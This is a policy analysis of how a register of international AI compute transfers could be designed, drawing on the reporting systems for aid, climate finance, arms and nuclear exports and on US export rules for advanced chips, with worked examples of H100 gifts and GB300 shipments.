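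The price shows whether a transfer was a gift or a sale, but without a quantity, readers can't tell whether a higher price reflects more computing or more expensive computing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) avoids this problem in its arms data by using a unit based on military capability. Recording both price and quantity also makes exaggeration easier to spot. If the cloud firm announced a gift of $8 million and the register showed 720,000 H100-hours, anyone could divide the dollars by the hours, get about $11 an hour, and see that the firm had used a list price.

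## Lessons from the reporting of aid and climate finance

Foreign aid reporting is the closest thing to a working model for an AI register, because donor governments have reported their aid to a common body since the early 1960s. Its formats can already record gifts in kind, staged deliveries and money that passes through several intermediaries. But they record amounts of money and rarely quantities, and an entry for compute needs both.

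Four schemes gather this information in different ways. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects donors' reports in its Creditor Reporting System (CRS). Organisations that follow the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) publish their reports directly. AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, reconstructs Chinese loans and grants that the Chinese government does not itemise in public. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, both givers and recipients are asked to report.

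| Scheme | Who reports | How often | Who checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | Donor governments, multilateral agencies and some foundations, to the OECD | Yearly | OECD staff, against the donor's own totals | Nearly all official aid from the OECD's donor committee; not China or India |
| IATI | Any organisation, on the open web | Ideally every quarter | Software, for format only | Well over 1,000 publishers, few of them recipient governments |
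| AidData | Researchers, without the giver's help | Irregular releases | The researchers, by comparing sources | $2.2 trillion in Chinese loans and grants, 2000–2023 (2025 release) |
| Paris Agreement | Governments, to the UN climate secretariat | Every two years | Expert teams, for support provided only | Compulsory for developed countries, optional for most others |

### How donors report to the OECD

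The OECD and the World Bank set up the Creditor Reporting System (CRS) in 1967 to track developing countries' debts. Members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donor governments, now file a yearly spreadsheet to it with 70 columns and a row for each activity. The current rulebook, the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), which the committee approved in May, requires each year's data by 15 July of the next year. If a ministry received support in January, the donor would have about 18 months to report it in detail.

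The opening fields identify the donor, the agency whose budget pays, the date of the commitment and a ten-digit number for the activity. Later fields give the recipient country, the type of finance, the channel (the organisation that carries out the work) and a purpose code for the sector the aid is meant to develop. The next fields contain a free-text description, scores for policy objectives such as gender equality, and the amounts committed and paid out. Loans and investments have further fields for interest and repayment.

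The ten-digit number given to each commitment is probably the feature of aid reporting most worth copying. A commitment is a firm written obligation backed by funds, and a disbursement puts resources at the recipient's disposal. Each disbursement should carry the number of the original commitment, so that an analyst can see how much of the commitment the donor has disbursed. But some donors cannot trace their old commitments and report payments under new numbers. Others do not record commitments at all, so they copy the disbursement into the commitment field and add a code to mark it as an estimate. An analyst who overlooks the code will conclude that these donors disburse exactly what they commit.

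OECD staff add up a donor's individual entries and compare the sums with totals that the donor supplies separately. They also read project descriptions to see whether the purpose codes fit. These checks catch missing rows and coding mistakes, but all the evidence comes from the donor. Even the OECD's figures on what developing countries receive come from donors and multilateral agencies, because the recipients don't file reports.

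The OECD's aid statistics deal better with double counting. Suppose Norway pays into a general UN fund, which mixes the money with other donors' contributions and then pays for a project in Malawi. The OECD counts Norway's payment in its statistics on giving and the fund's payment in its statistics on receipts, so no total includes both. The drawback is that nobody can tell which project Norway paid for, and the AI fund that Guterres proposed would have the same problem.

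Coverage of DAC members' official aid is nearly complete. The OECD also requests data from providers outside the committee, although China and India do not report. For AI, the definition of aid and related finance leaves a bigger gap. The OECD excludes military equipment and counts only dealings with listed developing countries and international organisations, so a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates would not appear. A cash sale of chips to Kenya would not appear either, because it is ordinary trade.

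### How organisations publish through IATI

IATI began in 2008, partly in response to demands for more current data than yearly statistics can offer. A publisher puts a machine-readable file online and lists it in a central registry. Each activity in the file has an identifier, a country, a sector, dates, a budget and the names of the organisations that fund or carry it out. The activity also includes its transactions, each with a type (such as commitment, disbursement or incoming funds), a date, a value, a provider and a receiver.

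The "incoming funds" type allows something close to two-sided reporting. A charity can report the money it received and cite the donor's activity number, so that a reader can compare the two files. The recipient's file is often missing, however, because few recipient governments publish. Adding up the files can also count the same money more than once, since a donor, a UN agency and a charity may each correctly report it as it passes from one to the next.

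IATI borrows much of its vocabulary from the OECD. Its sector list, *DAC 5 Digit Sector*, uses the OECD's purpose codes, and Code for IATI's *CRS Channel Code* copies the OECD's codes for types of organisation. The shared codes make the two schemes easier to compare, but where the OECD has no category for something, IATI often has none either.

### A thousand chips in both formats

If an American cloud firm gave Kenya's health ministry free use of 1,000 H100s for 30 days to train a model to read X-rays, it would be giving 720,000 chip-hours, worth between $0.4 million and $8 million depending on the price chosen. At a market rent of $2.82 per chip-hour, the entries would look roughly like this.

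| Fact | OECD | IATI |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | The firm, as a private provider (code 6) | The firm, as a private-sector publisher |
| Recipient | Kenya, with the ministry as channel | Kenya, with the ministry as receiver |
| Type of flow | Private development finance (30) | Same code |
| Type of finance | Grant (110) | Same code |
| Purpose | A health code | Same code |
| Dates | Commitment, expected start and end | Planned and actual start and end |
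| Value | 2,030 (thousand dollars) | Disbursement of $2,030,400 |
| Chip-hours provided and used | Free text only | Possible as a result the publisher defines |
| Chip model, number running together | Free text only | Free text only |
| Site of the data centre | Free text only | Possible as the activity's location |
| Who can switch the service off | Free text only | Free text only |
| Ministry's confirmation | No field | Only if the ministry publishes its own file |

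The gift may not belong in the OECD system. The main rules cover development spending by profit-making companies if the motive is not primarily commercial, but the code for private grants, in the annexes, covers only grants from foundations, charities and other civil society organisations. A cloud firm that hopes to win the ministry as a customer might also fail the test of motive.

The valuation is also open to argument. Where possible, donors should value aid in kind at international or national market prices at the time of the transfer. Otherwise, they should use what the official sector paid for the goods. The rule doesn't specify which market price to use, so the firm could argue for its list price and report almost $8 million. The fallback wouldn't resolve this, because no government bought anything.

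Delivery is also hard to date. For aid in kind, the OECD prefers to use the date when ownership transfers, which never happens when a ministry uses chips in someone else's data centre. A reporter would have to use the general definition instead, which treats resources as delivered once they are at the recipient's disposal. The whole $2.03 million would then count as delivered even if nobody at the ministry logged in.

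The OECD's category for in-kind donations covers goods, including equipment, but does not mention services such as computing time. Treating the month of computing time as a loan of hardware could remove it from the statistics, since the OECD excludes loans of a year or less. A related scheme, Total Official Support for Sustainable Development (TOSSD), covers a wider range of official support. Under TOSSD's *explanatory notes*, providers report the amount disbursed "either directly or through in-kind contributions", but this too is a sum of money, not a number of chip-hours.

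The entry would be much simpler if a donor government rented the chips for the ministry. The government would report the rental as official aid and name the firm as the channel, which would make clear who is credited with the transfer. It would also have to state whether the ministry could have chosen a supplier from another country. The OECD calls aid "tied" when donors restrict that choice. A register of AI transfers would benefit from the same field, because free computing credits usually work with only one company's cloud.

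Free text can hold almost any fact that has no field of its own, but nobody can reliably add up amounts recorded that way. IATI comes closer to recording quantities, because a publisher can define an indicator and give a target and an actual figure. But one publisher might count GPU-hours and another servers, so a register would have to prescribe the unit.

### Tracing transfers without the giver's help

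AidData calls its method Tracking Underreported Financial Flows. Researchers first identify possible projects from government documents, debt records, embassy websites and news reports in several languages. They then search for more sources on each project, preferring official records, and fill in the lender, borrower, amount, terms and dates. Reviewers remove duplicates and rate how well the sources support each record. AidData separates pledges from signed commitments and publishes its sources so that others can challenge an entry.

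The method has worked on a large scale. AidData's 2023 release listed 20,985 projects in 165 low- and middle-income countries, worth $1.34 trillion. The 2025 release totals $2.2 trillion, but it covers more years and adds high-income countries, so the increase doesn't measure how much lending grew.

Such a dataset gives a minimum count, because researchers can't record a deal that left no trace. Loans tend to leave many traces, such as parliamentary approvals and repayment schedules. A large data centre would probably leave many too, but a contract for rented compute may leave no public record. A register could use this method to look for data centres that its members had failed to report, but it would still need the parties' own reports for most cloud services.

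### Reports from both sides under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to include the climate support they provide in their biennial transparency reports, and encourages other providers to do the same. Developing countries should report what support they need and what they have received. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, but many governments missed the deadline. The next are due at the end of 2026. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

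The tables for finance provided have fields for the year, amount, recipient, channel, financial instrument, sector and status (committed or disbursed). The tables for finance received have similar fields, along with the organisation that carried out the work and the results. Together the tables cover both sides of a transfer, but they do not require a common project number, so matching entries means comparing titles, dates and amounts by hand.

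Technology and capacity-building have separate tables, which would be the natural model for reporting transfers of compute and training. Both have columns for the title, description, recipient and status of each activity, and the technology table also has one for the type of technology. Neither has a column for an amount, in money or any other unit, so a government could report that it had supplied a supercomputer for weather forecasting without giving its size or cost.

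Expert teams review what developed countries report about the support they provide, mainly to check that it follows the reporting rules. The agreement does not subject reports of support received to the same review. When a provider's report and a recipient's report differ, no one is responsible for finding out which is right.

### Where the numbers went wrong

The best-known dispute over valuing aid in kind concerns surplus COVID-19 vaccines. Rich countries had bought more doses than they needed and gave some away, often close to the expiry date. The OECD's preliminary aid figures for 2021 included about 357 million surplus doses, valued at $2.3 billion, and donors could count up to $6.72 per dose. Campaigners objected that governments had bought the doses for their own populations, so giving them away involved no new sacrifice. Donors could reply that the recipients still got a useful vaccine.

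Both arguments are reasonable, because one is about cost to the giver and the other about value to the recipient, and a single price can't represent both. Lending idle chips raises the same question, which is another reason for a register to record cost and market value separately. The register should also record whether the hardware was surplus, because an old chip, like a vaccine close to its expiry date, may be worth much less to the user.

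Donors have also overstated how much of their aid concerns climate change. The OECD asks them to score each project 2 if climate is a principal objective, 1 if it is a significant but secondary one, and 0 if it is neither. A blank means that nobody assessed the project. Donors must only give a 2 if they can say that the project would not have gone ahead without its climate objective. A score of 1 does not show how much of the budget concerns climate. When donors convert such projects into climate finance, some count 40% of the budget, while others have counted all of it.

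The charity CARE tested some of these claims in *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021). It examined 112 projects in six countries and concluded that donors had overstated spending on climate adaptation by 42%. CARE campaigns for more climate finance and chose which projects to examine, so the percentage may not hold for all aid, but the weakness in the scoring system is clear without it.

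Disagreement over totals has been even wider. In 2009 developed countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, without an agreed definition of climate finance. The OECD estimated in 2015 that these countries had provided and mobilised about $62 billion in 2014. India's finance ministry replied that the only credible figure was $2.2 billion, which counted just the payments from dedicated climate funds.

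| Year | OECD estimate | Oxfam's estimate of the real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $21–24.5 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion |

Most of the difference between the climate finance totals of the OECD and the charity Oxfam comes from what they count. The OECD includes loans at face value and private finance. Oxfam counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, reduces the value of projects where climate is a secondary aim, and leaves out private finance. Donors reached their goal in 2022, two years late, according to the OECD's figures, but were still far short of it according to Oxfam's.

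In 2018, the OECD stopped counting loans at face value in its main aid figures. It now counts their "grant equivalent", which is larger when a loan has a lower interest rate or a longer repayment period. In one OECD example, 1,000 paid out as a loan counts as 679. Governments that promise a total for AI support would be wise to agree on counting rules before they announce the figure, because afterwards each side will know which definition favours it.

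The largest documented gap between support given and support received is in Chinese lending. In 2021 AidData estimated that recipient governments had underreported their actual and potential debts to China by about $385 billion. Many of the borrowers were state-owned companies or joint ventures, so the loans did not appear in the central government's accounts. A finance ministry might likewise have no record of chips that a foreign lender supplied to a joint venture, even if the lender reported the deal correctly.

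Some gaps between donors' and recipients' figures result from the rules on what counts as aid. Donors' totals include administrative costs, scholarships at their own universities and certain costs of hosting refugees, although little of this money may reach the recipient country's institutions. A German scholarship for a Kenyan engineer counts as aid to Kenya, but Kenya's treasury receives nothing. Two-sided reporting would reveal many such differences, and a register's staff would need to rule them out before accusing anyone of a false report.

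### Private money and confidential deals

Private foundations can report to the OECD through the same spreadsheet as governments, and the Gates Foundation has done so for more than a decade. When a government funds a charity, the OECD subtracts that money from the charity's own outflow to avoid counting it twice. It does not treat tax relief on donations as government aid. Under the same rules, a company's free computing would be recorded as entirely private if the state supported it through a tax deduction, but as partly public if the state paid the same amount as a grant.

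The OECD also counts private finance that governments have "mobilised", meaning private investment that would not have happened without official support. It admits that evidence of this effect is often unavailable, so it relies on agreed assumptions for each type of support. If a development bank guarantees a $100 million loan for a data centre in Nairobi, the whole loan counts as mobilised, even if the bank never has to pay. If several official bodies are involved, they divide the amount among themselves.

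Mobilised finance can come from within the recipient country. Kenyan banks, for example, might have lent the entire $100 million. The OECD therefore reports mobilised finance separately from flows out of donor countries, and an AI register should do the same. Otherwise, a recipient's own savings could appear as foreign support.

The more commercial a deal is, the less the OECD publishes about it. Anyone can see the details of official aid. For public investments in private companies, the OECD publishes most fields but withholds interest rates, expected returns and arrears. For other official finance, such as loans on near-market terms, it keeps individual deals confidential and publishes totals for a sector in a country only if they combine at least three activities.

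Export credits and private investments on market terms get the strongest protection from disclosure. The OECD may publish only what one donor country provided to a whole region, what a group of donors provided to one country, or totals by sector. A reader could see American export credits to Africa as a whole, or credits from several donors to Kenya, but not American credits to Kenya. A register of AI transfers under the same rule would hide who gave to whom, which is often the most important fact.

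Firms have reasons to keep their deals confidential. The three-activity rule, which withholds any total covering fewer than three activities, seems a convenient compromise between confidentiality and disclosure, but it would work less well for AI because there are few large suppliers. Three cloud contracts in one small country might all belong to the same company, and its competitors could then use the published total to work out how much business it does there. If there were fewer than three contracts, no figure would be published. A register could let its staff see every entry and publish only broader totals, but the staff would then have to protect some valuable secrets.

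### Finding AI in the aid data

The OECD's 2026 reporting rules have no agreed hashtag for AI. Members have defined five hashtags, on COVID-19, digitalisation, refugees, returning refugees and internally displaced people. The definition of #Digitalisation includes international governance of AI, but also connectivity, cybersecurity and digital technology in any sector, so a fibre-optic cable and a course for AI regulators could carry the same hashtag. Using it is also voluntary.

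Purpose codes are no better for finding AI, because they identify the part of the economy or society that a project is meant to develop. The Kenyan X-ray model belongs under health and a crop-forecasting model under agriculture, even if both run on identical chips. Donors may add keywords such as "AI" or "machine learning", and IATI publishers can define their own tags. But without a shared definition, a count of these labels would partly reflect how readily each donor uses them. Researchers can search the project descriptions, but donors vary in how much they write.

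DAC members could agree on an AI hashtag by consensus, and it would normally take effect the following calendar year. A yes-or-no label would allow the same inflation as the climate scores, since a $50 million hospital project with a $200,000 AI diagnostic tool would count in full as AI spending. The CRS already lets donors divide a project between purpose codes by percentage. The same method would assign 0.4% of the project's budget to the tool.

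## Lessons from the reporting of arms and nuclear exports

Unlike most aid statistics, reports on arms and nuclear exports count objects. A government that sells tanks reports how many it sold and to which country, but often not the price. Sellers and buyers are both asked to report each delivery to the main arms register. After three decades, researchers have a fair idea how often the two reports match, and the rate is discouragingly low.

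### The UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 to expose dangerous build-ups of weapons, mainly with the Middle East in mind. Each year the UN asks every member state to report its exports and imports in seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles and their launchers. Exporters state how many items in each category they delivered to each country, and importers state how many they received from each. Governments can add the model and other remarks, and can also report small arms, military stocks and weapons bought from their own industry. The UN then publishes the reports.

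Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is voluntary. Participation fell from a peak of 124 states in 2001 to fewer than 50 for 2016 and 2017 (Wezeman 2019, *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*), then recovered to 68 for 2024 (Stohl and Bramlett 2025, *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*). Exporters have been much more diligent than importers. For 2017, nine of the ten largest exporters reported, but only three of the ten largest importers did. Exporters name their customers, so the Register still captures over 90% of the global arms trade, the UN's disarmament office estimates.

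The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, made similar reports compulsory for its parties, which do not include the United States or Russia. Each party must report by 31 May on the previous year's exports and imports, including small arms. The treaty's rules on content are looser than the Register's. A government may report either deliveries or the licences it granted, give either the number of items or their value, and leave out anything commercially sensitive or relevant to national security.

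The Arms Trade Treaty's legal duty to report has helped less than one might expect. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) shows that 70 of the 115 parties that owed a report for 2025, or 61%, had submitted one by late August 2026. The rate for 2015 eventually reached 87%. Much of the decline comes from newer members without established systems for controlling arms. The treaty's secretariat calculated that 83% of the 61 states that already owed a report for 2015 had reported for 2024. Of the 23 parties that had never reported by October 2025, 17 were among the world's least developed countries or small island states. A register of AI transfers would include many such countries as recipients, and compulsory reporting would not give them the staff to write the reports.

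Reusing existing reports has worked better. Since 2021 the treaty's standard form has included a box that governments can tick to let the UN use the same data for the Register. They ticked it on 41 of the 70 reports for 2025. Stohl and Bramlett attribute part of the Register's recovery to this change and to more active encouragement from the UN.

Many of the treaty reports are of little use to outsiders, however. Governments can restrict a report to the secretariat and the other parties, and the share that do so rose from 7% for 2015 to 34% for 2020, then settled at around 30%. Of the 50 governments that published reports for 2024, 15 indicated that they had withheld something. Iceland gave the number of items but did not name any countries. Control Arms, a campaign coalition, judged in *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) that only 23% of parties had filed a report for 2024 detailed enough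 to be meaningfully transparent.

### Why exporters and importers disagree

UNODA's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) calls the Register's two-sided reporting a "built-in verification mechanism". Wezeman tested this mechanism by trying to pair every export entry for 2017 with an import entry. An entry might be 23 tanks from Poland to Czechia.

| Entries for 2017 | Exports | Imports |
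|---|---|---|
| Matched | 20 | 20 |
| Other country reported, but no match | 61 | 33 |
| Other country did not report | 141 | 7 |
| Outside the Register's scope, or clear errors | 78 | 23 |

Even when both governments had taken part, only 25% of relevant export entries and 38% of import entries matched, even though Wezeman accepted numbers that differed by up to a quarter. An earlier check by SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm institute where he works, covered the incomplete reports then available for 2014. Among 50 transfers between countries that had both reported, the figures agreed exactly in five cases and differed in six. In the other 39, one side had not mentioned the transfer.

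Most known causes of mismatches between exporters' and importers' reports are mundane, such as timing. The United States handed several F-16 combat aircraft to Iraq in 2014, but they flew to Iraq only in 2015, so the two governments could honestly report the transfer in different years. Chips shipped in December that begin operating in March would cause the same problem.

Governments also disagree on whether a transfer has happened. The United States doesn't report weapons that it leases or lends, because it remains their legal owner, but the borrowers often do. If a compute register followed the same rule, suppliers could leave most transfers unreported, because loans and rentals may outnumber sales. Weapons that arrive as kits cause a similar problem, because the importer may count them as domestic production. Import figures could also omit chips that are shipped separately and built into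 servers by a local firm.

Some governments report arms exports based on licences instead of actual deliveries. Britain reported exporting eight Typhoon aircraft in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11 to Saudi Arabia. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average based on licences that last several years. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, 12 of the 22 countries that publicly reported exporting major weapons in 2024 gave actual deliveries, four gave licences, three mixed the two, and three didn't specify.

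Some reports also contain mistakes. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16s to Egypt in 2013, but only eight arrived before it suspended most military aid. The other 12 arrived in 2015.

Comparing two states' reports can reveal information that one of them withheld. Australia reported importing missiles or launchers from the United States in 2017 but gave the quantity as "Not declared", while the United States reported exporting four. The method fails if both states leave out the same deal. Russia delivered at least four tanks to Belarus in 2017, according to a public announcement that year, but neither country reported them. Wezeman can't tell whether this was an oversight or an agreement not to report the delivery.

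A 25% match rate therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the entries are false, and a compute register shouldn't treat every mismatch as a sign of cheating. The register could avoid many mismatches by defining the delivery date, requiring both sides to report loans, and giving each transfer a reference number that both sides use. The reference number would matter most, because without it one delivery can look like two when the two sides record different dates or categories.

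### SIPRI's unit

SIPRI's arms transfers database, which goes back to 1950, combines the UN Register with newspapers, trade journals, company reports and parliamentary records, so it doesn't rely on governments to report. AidData tracks Chinese loans in much the same way. Each SIPRI record gives the supplier, the recipient, the weapon, the numbers ordered and delivered, and the dates. Brackets mark uncertain figures. The database counts gifts as well as loans and leases of at least three months, so it includes some transfers that American reports to the Register leave out.

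To add up tanks, ships and missiles, SIPRI gives each type of weapon a trend-indicator value (TIV), which measures its worth as a military resource. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, researchers first value a core set of weapons using their known production costs. If they don't know what a weapon cost, they compare it with the most similar core weapon from the same period on weight, speed, range and payload, and on features such as electronics and engines. A used weapon gets 40% of the value of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has substantially refurbished it.

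The trend-indicator value (TIV) of a delivery is the value of one item multiplied by the number delivered. In 2021 France delivered six Rafale combat aircraft to Qatar. Each has a TIV of 55 million, so the delivery counted as 330 million. In the same year Italy delivered 50 used armoured vehicles to Jordan. Each counted as 0.9 million, compared with 2.25 million for a new one, so the delivery counted as 45 million.

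SIPRI doesn't base these figures on the prices paid, although they look like sums of money. *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, an older SIPRI account from 2007, gives three reasons for not using contract prices. Often there is no reliable figure. When there is, it usually covers the whole deal, including spare parts, ammunition and training. And the credit terms or discount may be secret. Prices would also hide gifts, since an expensive aircraft given away adds nothing to financial statistics but is as capable as one that was bought. SIPRI therefore warns against comparing TIV totals with military budgets or GDP. The totals are meant for measuring trends and shares. For example, SIPRI found that the volume of major arms transfers rose by 9.2% between 2016–20 and 2021–25.

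One weakness of the unit is that the 40% rule applies whether a used tank is nearly new or nearly scrap. The value also doesn't reflect the recipient's skill, so an aircraft counts the same in a well-trained air force as in one that can barely fly it. Leaving out skill is reasonable for a measure of resources, and a compute unit would need to do the same. A thousand chips would count equally even if the ministry receiving them had no engineers.

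A similar unit for compute could give the H100 a value of 1 and rate every other chip against it. The ratings should use measured performance on an agreed set of training and text-generation tasks, which would reflect the memory and networking that TPP leaves out. If tests put a Rubin at 5, rather than the nearly 9 that TPP implies, the 27,500 Rubins planned for Japan would count as 137,500 H100s instead of about 243,000. For chips that only the maker can test, the staff would have to estimate a value from the closest known chip, as SIPRI does.

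Prices would be a poor basis for such a unit. SIPRI can assume that an aircraft costing twice as much is roughly twice the resource, but the rental price of an H200 rose by 160% in nine months while the chip stayed the same. SIPRI's discount for used weapons would also suit chips poorly. A three-year-old H100 calculates as fast as a new one and mainly has less life left, so recording its age would be better. The three-month minimum for loans would be far too long, because enough chips can train a capable model in a month. Any minimum should depend on the amount of computing as well as the length of the loan.

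SIPRI's most useful practice may be recalculating its whole database, back to the first year, when it changes its method, so that a new rule doesn't look like a change in the arms trade. A compute register would need to be recalculated often, because new chips appear every year or two, and one body would need the authority to set the values.

### Nuclear exports and confirmation on request

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its traditional inspections focused on declared material and missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access. More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force.

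The protocol requires states to declare their exports of listed equipment and materials, such as reactor vessels, centrifuge parts and heavy water. For each export, the exporting state reports what the item is, the quantity, where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it, and the actual or expected export date. It sends these declarations every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The importing state does not have to file a matching report, but if the IAEA asks, it must confirm the exporter's information within 60 days.

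The IAEA's arrangement suits chips better than the UN Register does because it puts the routine work on exporters. There are few of them, they usually have licensing offices, and the arms data suggest that they are the ones who will report. The IAEA can ask importers about anything that looks odd, such as a large order from a country with no reactor. Under a similar arrangement for chips, a small importing country would only have to answer occasional questions.

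The protocol also sensibly exempts small exports. For instance, exporters declare heavy water only if they send one country more than 200 kilograms of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in it, within 12 months, so splitting an order into small parcels doesn't avoid the limit. A chip register could add up computing power in the same way, though by ultimate parent instead of by country. The IAEA's board can amend the equipment list without renegotiating the protocol, and a list of chips would need amending much more often.

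The case for borrowing from the nuclear system rests largely on the small number of suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, followed by a record of its successive holders and random audits. Under his proposal, only countries that met international safeguards could eventually import such chips. A register could adopt the numbering without this import control.

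Concentrated production makes it easier to count chips as they leave the factory, but it helps much less afterwards. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before its 2015 nuclear agreement, which occupied diplomats and inspectors for years. The planned facility in Japan alone will have more chips than that. Most buyers are also private companies with ordinary civilian uses for the chips, and some resell them. A government can readily confirm that a reactor vessel arrived at its national power company, but it would need the legal power to ask a private data centre before it could confirm that 400 servers arrived there and have stayed.

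Remote use is a more basic problem. A centrifuge's location is good evidence of who benefits from it, because it enriches uranium on site. But a data centre can serve customers anywhere, so the "location of intended use" on the IAEA form would be accurate for chips without showing who benefits from them. A chip declaration would also have to name the operator and any large users, and somebody would have to update it when they changed, even though no export had taken place.

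Even identifying the exporter is difficult. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, and many never enter the United States on their way to the customer. If the place of export had to declare the transfer, as it does under the protocol, the duty would often fall on Taiwan, which is not a UN member. An agreement could instead assign the duty to the government that licenses the sale, usually the US government, or to the chip designer's home state.

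### Confidential notifications under Wassenaar

The protocol's export declarations go to an international agency, which keeps them confidential. Governments can also exchange reports with each other, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do. The arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Japan, India and most of Europe. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and each decides for itself what to license.

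Every six months, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report to one another the major weapons they have delivered to non-members. For dual-use goods, they mainly report the licences they refused to non-members. For the most sensitive of these goods, they also report, in summary form, the licences they granted or the transfers they made. If one member approves a sale that another refused in the previous three years, it should notify the rest within 60 days. Otherwise a buyer could go from one supplier to the next until one agreed. The public sees none of these notifications.

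For chips, such a club could let supplier governments share suspicious orders and the names of front companies, which they would never publish. Some governments seem to report only when few others can read the reports. China, Brazil and Nigeria have reported under the Arms Trade Treaty, but never publicly.

When members share reports only with each other, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, outsiders can't correct the record. SIPRI found the error about Egypt's F-16s because it could compare the American report with other sources. If AI transfers were reported confidentially, recipients outside the group could not dispute what a supplier claimed to have given them, so the reports would be nearly useless for checking promises of aid. Wassenaar's membership is also poorly suited to monitoring the chip trade. China, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and sales between members,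 such as American chips to India, fall outside the regular notifications. Changes to the control lists require consensus, so Russia can veto them. The United States introduced its limits on chips' total processing performance (TPP) outside the arrangement.

As a compromise, a register could give its staff and members the full entries and publish only part of them. The Arms Trade Treaty already allows this to some extent. For 2023, Finland published its arms exports but shared its import figures only with the secretariat and other parties.

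### Comparing customs records

Customs offices record most shipments twice, once when they leave a country and once when they enter another. Both countries publish the value by product and trading partner. An analyst can compare one country's recorded exports to another with the second country's recorded imports from the first, allow for freight and insurance, and examine any remaining gap. Neither country has to join a register for this comparison to be possible.

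In 2021, Federal Reserve economists Hunter Clark and Anna Wong compared American and Chinese data on all goods traded between the two countries. The US trade deficit with China fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2020 in the American data but barely changed in the Chinese data. They attributed much of the difference to American importers who understated their purchases to avoid new tariffs, and some of it to changes in Chinese tax rebates that gave exporters less reason to understate their sales. The gap was informative, but the trade figures alone could not have explained it.

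The gaps would be even harder to interpret for AI hardware. Customs offices everywhere use the same six-digit product codes, but these are broad. The code for processors covers the chips in phones and washing machines as well as AI chips, and a server with eight H100s shares a code with ordinary office servers. A smuggler could also declare AI servers as a different product on both the export and import forms, and the two records would then match.

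Re-exports also cause mismatches between countries' records. Suppose a server goes from Taiwan to a warehouse in Hong Kong and then to Malaysia. Taiwan may record an export to Hong Kong, while Malaysia, which classifies imports by country of origin, records an import from Taiwan. Taiwan's records then show no matching export to Malaysia. If the server only passed through Hong Kong, it is missing from Hong Kong's records too.

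NVIDIA's accounts provide an example for AI processors, though it compares invoices with deliveries rather than two customs records. In the company's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2%. NVIDIA explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. An analyst who compared NVIDIA's sales by billing location with Singapore's import data would wrongly conclude that billions of dollars' worth of chips were missing, when most had gone to other countries.

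Narrower product codes would help most. Countries can already add their own digits to the international code, and a country that used them to separate AI servers from other servers would know much better what it was importing. But it could only compare its import records with the exporting country's records if that country split the code in the same way.

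## What governments already require to be reported about compute

Customs codes rarely distinguish AI servers from office servers, but American export rules do, because they classify chips by total processing performance (TPP). These rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can demand information about a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

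The November rule mainly requires licences, and companies that must file reports usually do so to avoid needing a licence. Many of the duties depend on whether a customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (a "restricted company" in the table). The last row of the table comes from a separate January 2026 rule.

| Who is responsible | What BIS can see | When |
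|---|---|---|
| Supplier shipping to a US-headquartered recipient in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | A report on each shipment | By the first business day of the next month |
| Supplier to any data centre abroad | Records of the data centre's customer checks | The supplier needs them before shipping |
| Supplier or data centre, if restricted companies get over 12 million TPP | A licence application | Before the shipment or change of use; existing services need a licence by 17 February 2027 |
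| Supplier using the exclusion for recommender systems | The customer, the TPP and the checks made | As a condition of the exclusion |
| Exporter of H200-class chips to China | Sales figures, test results and certifications | With the licence application |

### Monthly reports on exempt shipments

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker ships 40 of NVIDIA's GB300 racks to an American cloud firm's data centre in Johor on 8 March 2027. Malaysia is one of five countries that the US Bureau of Industry and Security considers a high diversion risk, but the server maker doesn't need a licence if it reports the shipment by 1 April. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the parties, their parent companies, the destination, any further end users and the transaction date, along with the product's name, stock number, export classification, total processing performance (TPP) and quantity. Each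 rack has 72 GPUs and a TPP of 3.9 million, so this report would show a total of about 156 million TPP, equivalent to about 9,800 H100s.

These reports are much quicker than aid statistics. If the racks left on 31 March, the report would be due the next day.

The fields are close to what an international register would need for a chip shipment, but they don't include the price, so BIS could not tell from them whether the cloud firm bought the racks, borrowed them or got them free. They also don't show later use. If the cloud firm rented 30 of the racks to an Indonesian bank in May, the March report would still be correct, but BIS would not learn about the bank from it.

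Only the exporter has to report, so BIS has no second report to compare with the first. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, assigns the duty to the American recipient in a summary line but to the exporter in the body. Morrison Foerster also assigns it to the exporter.

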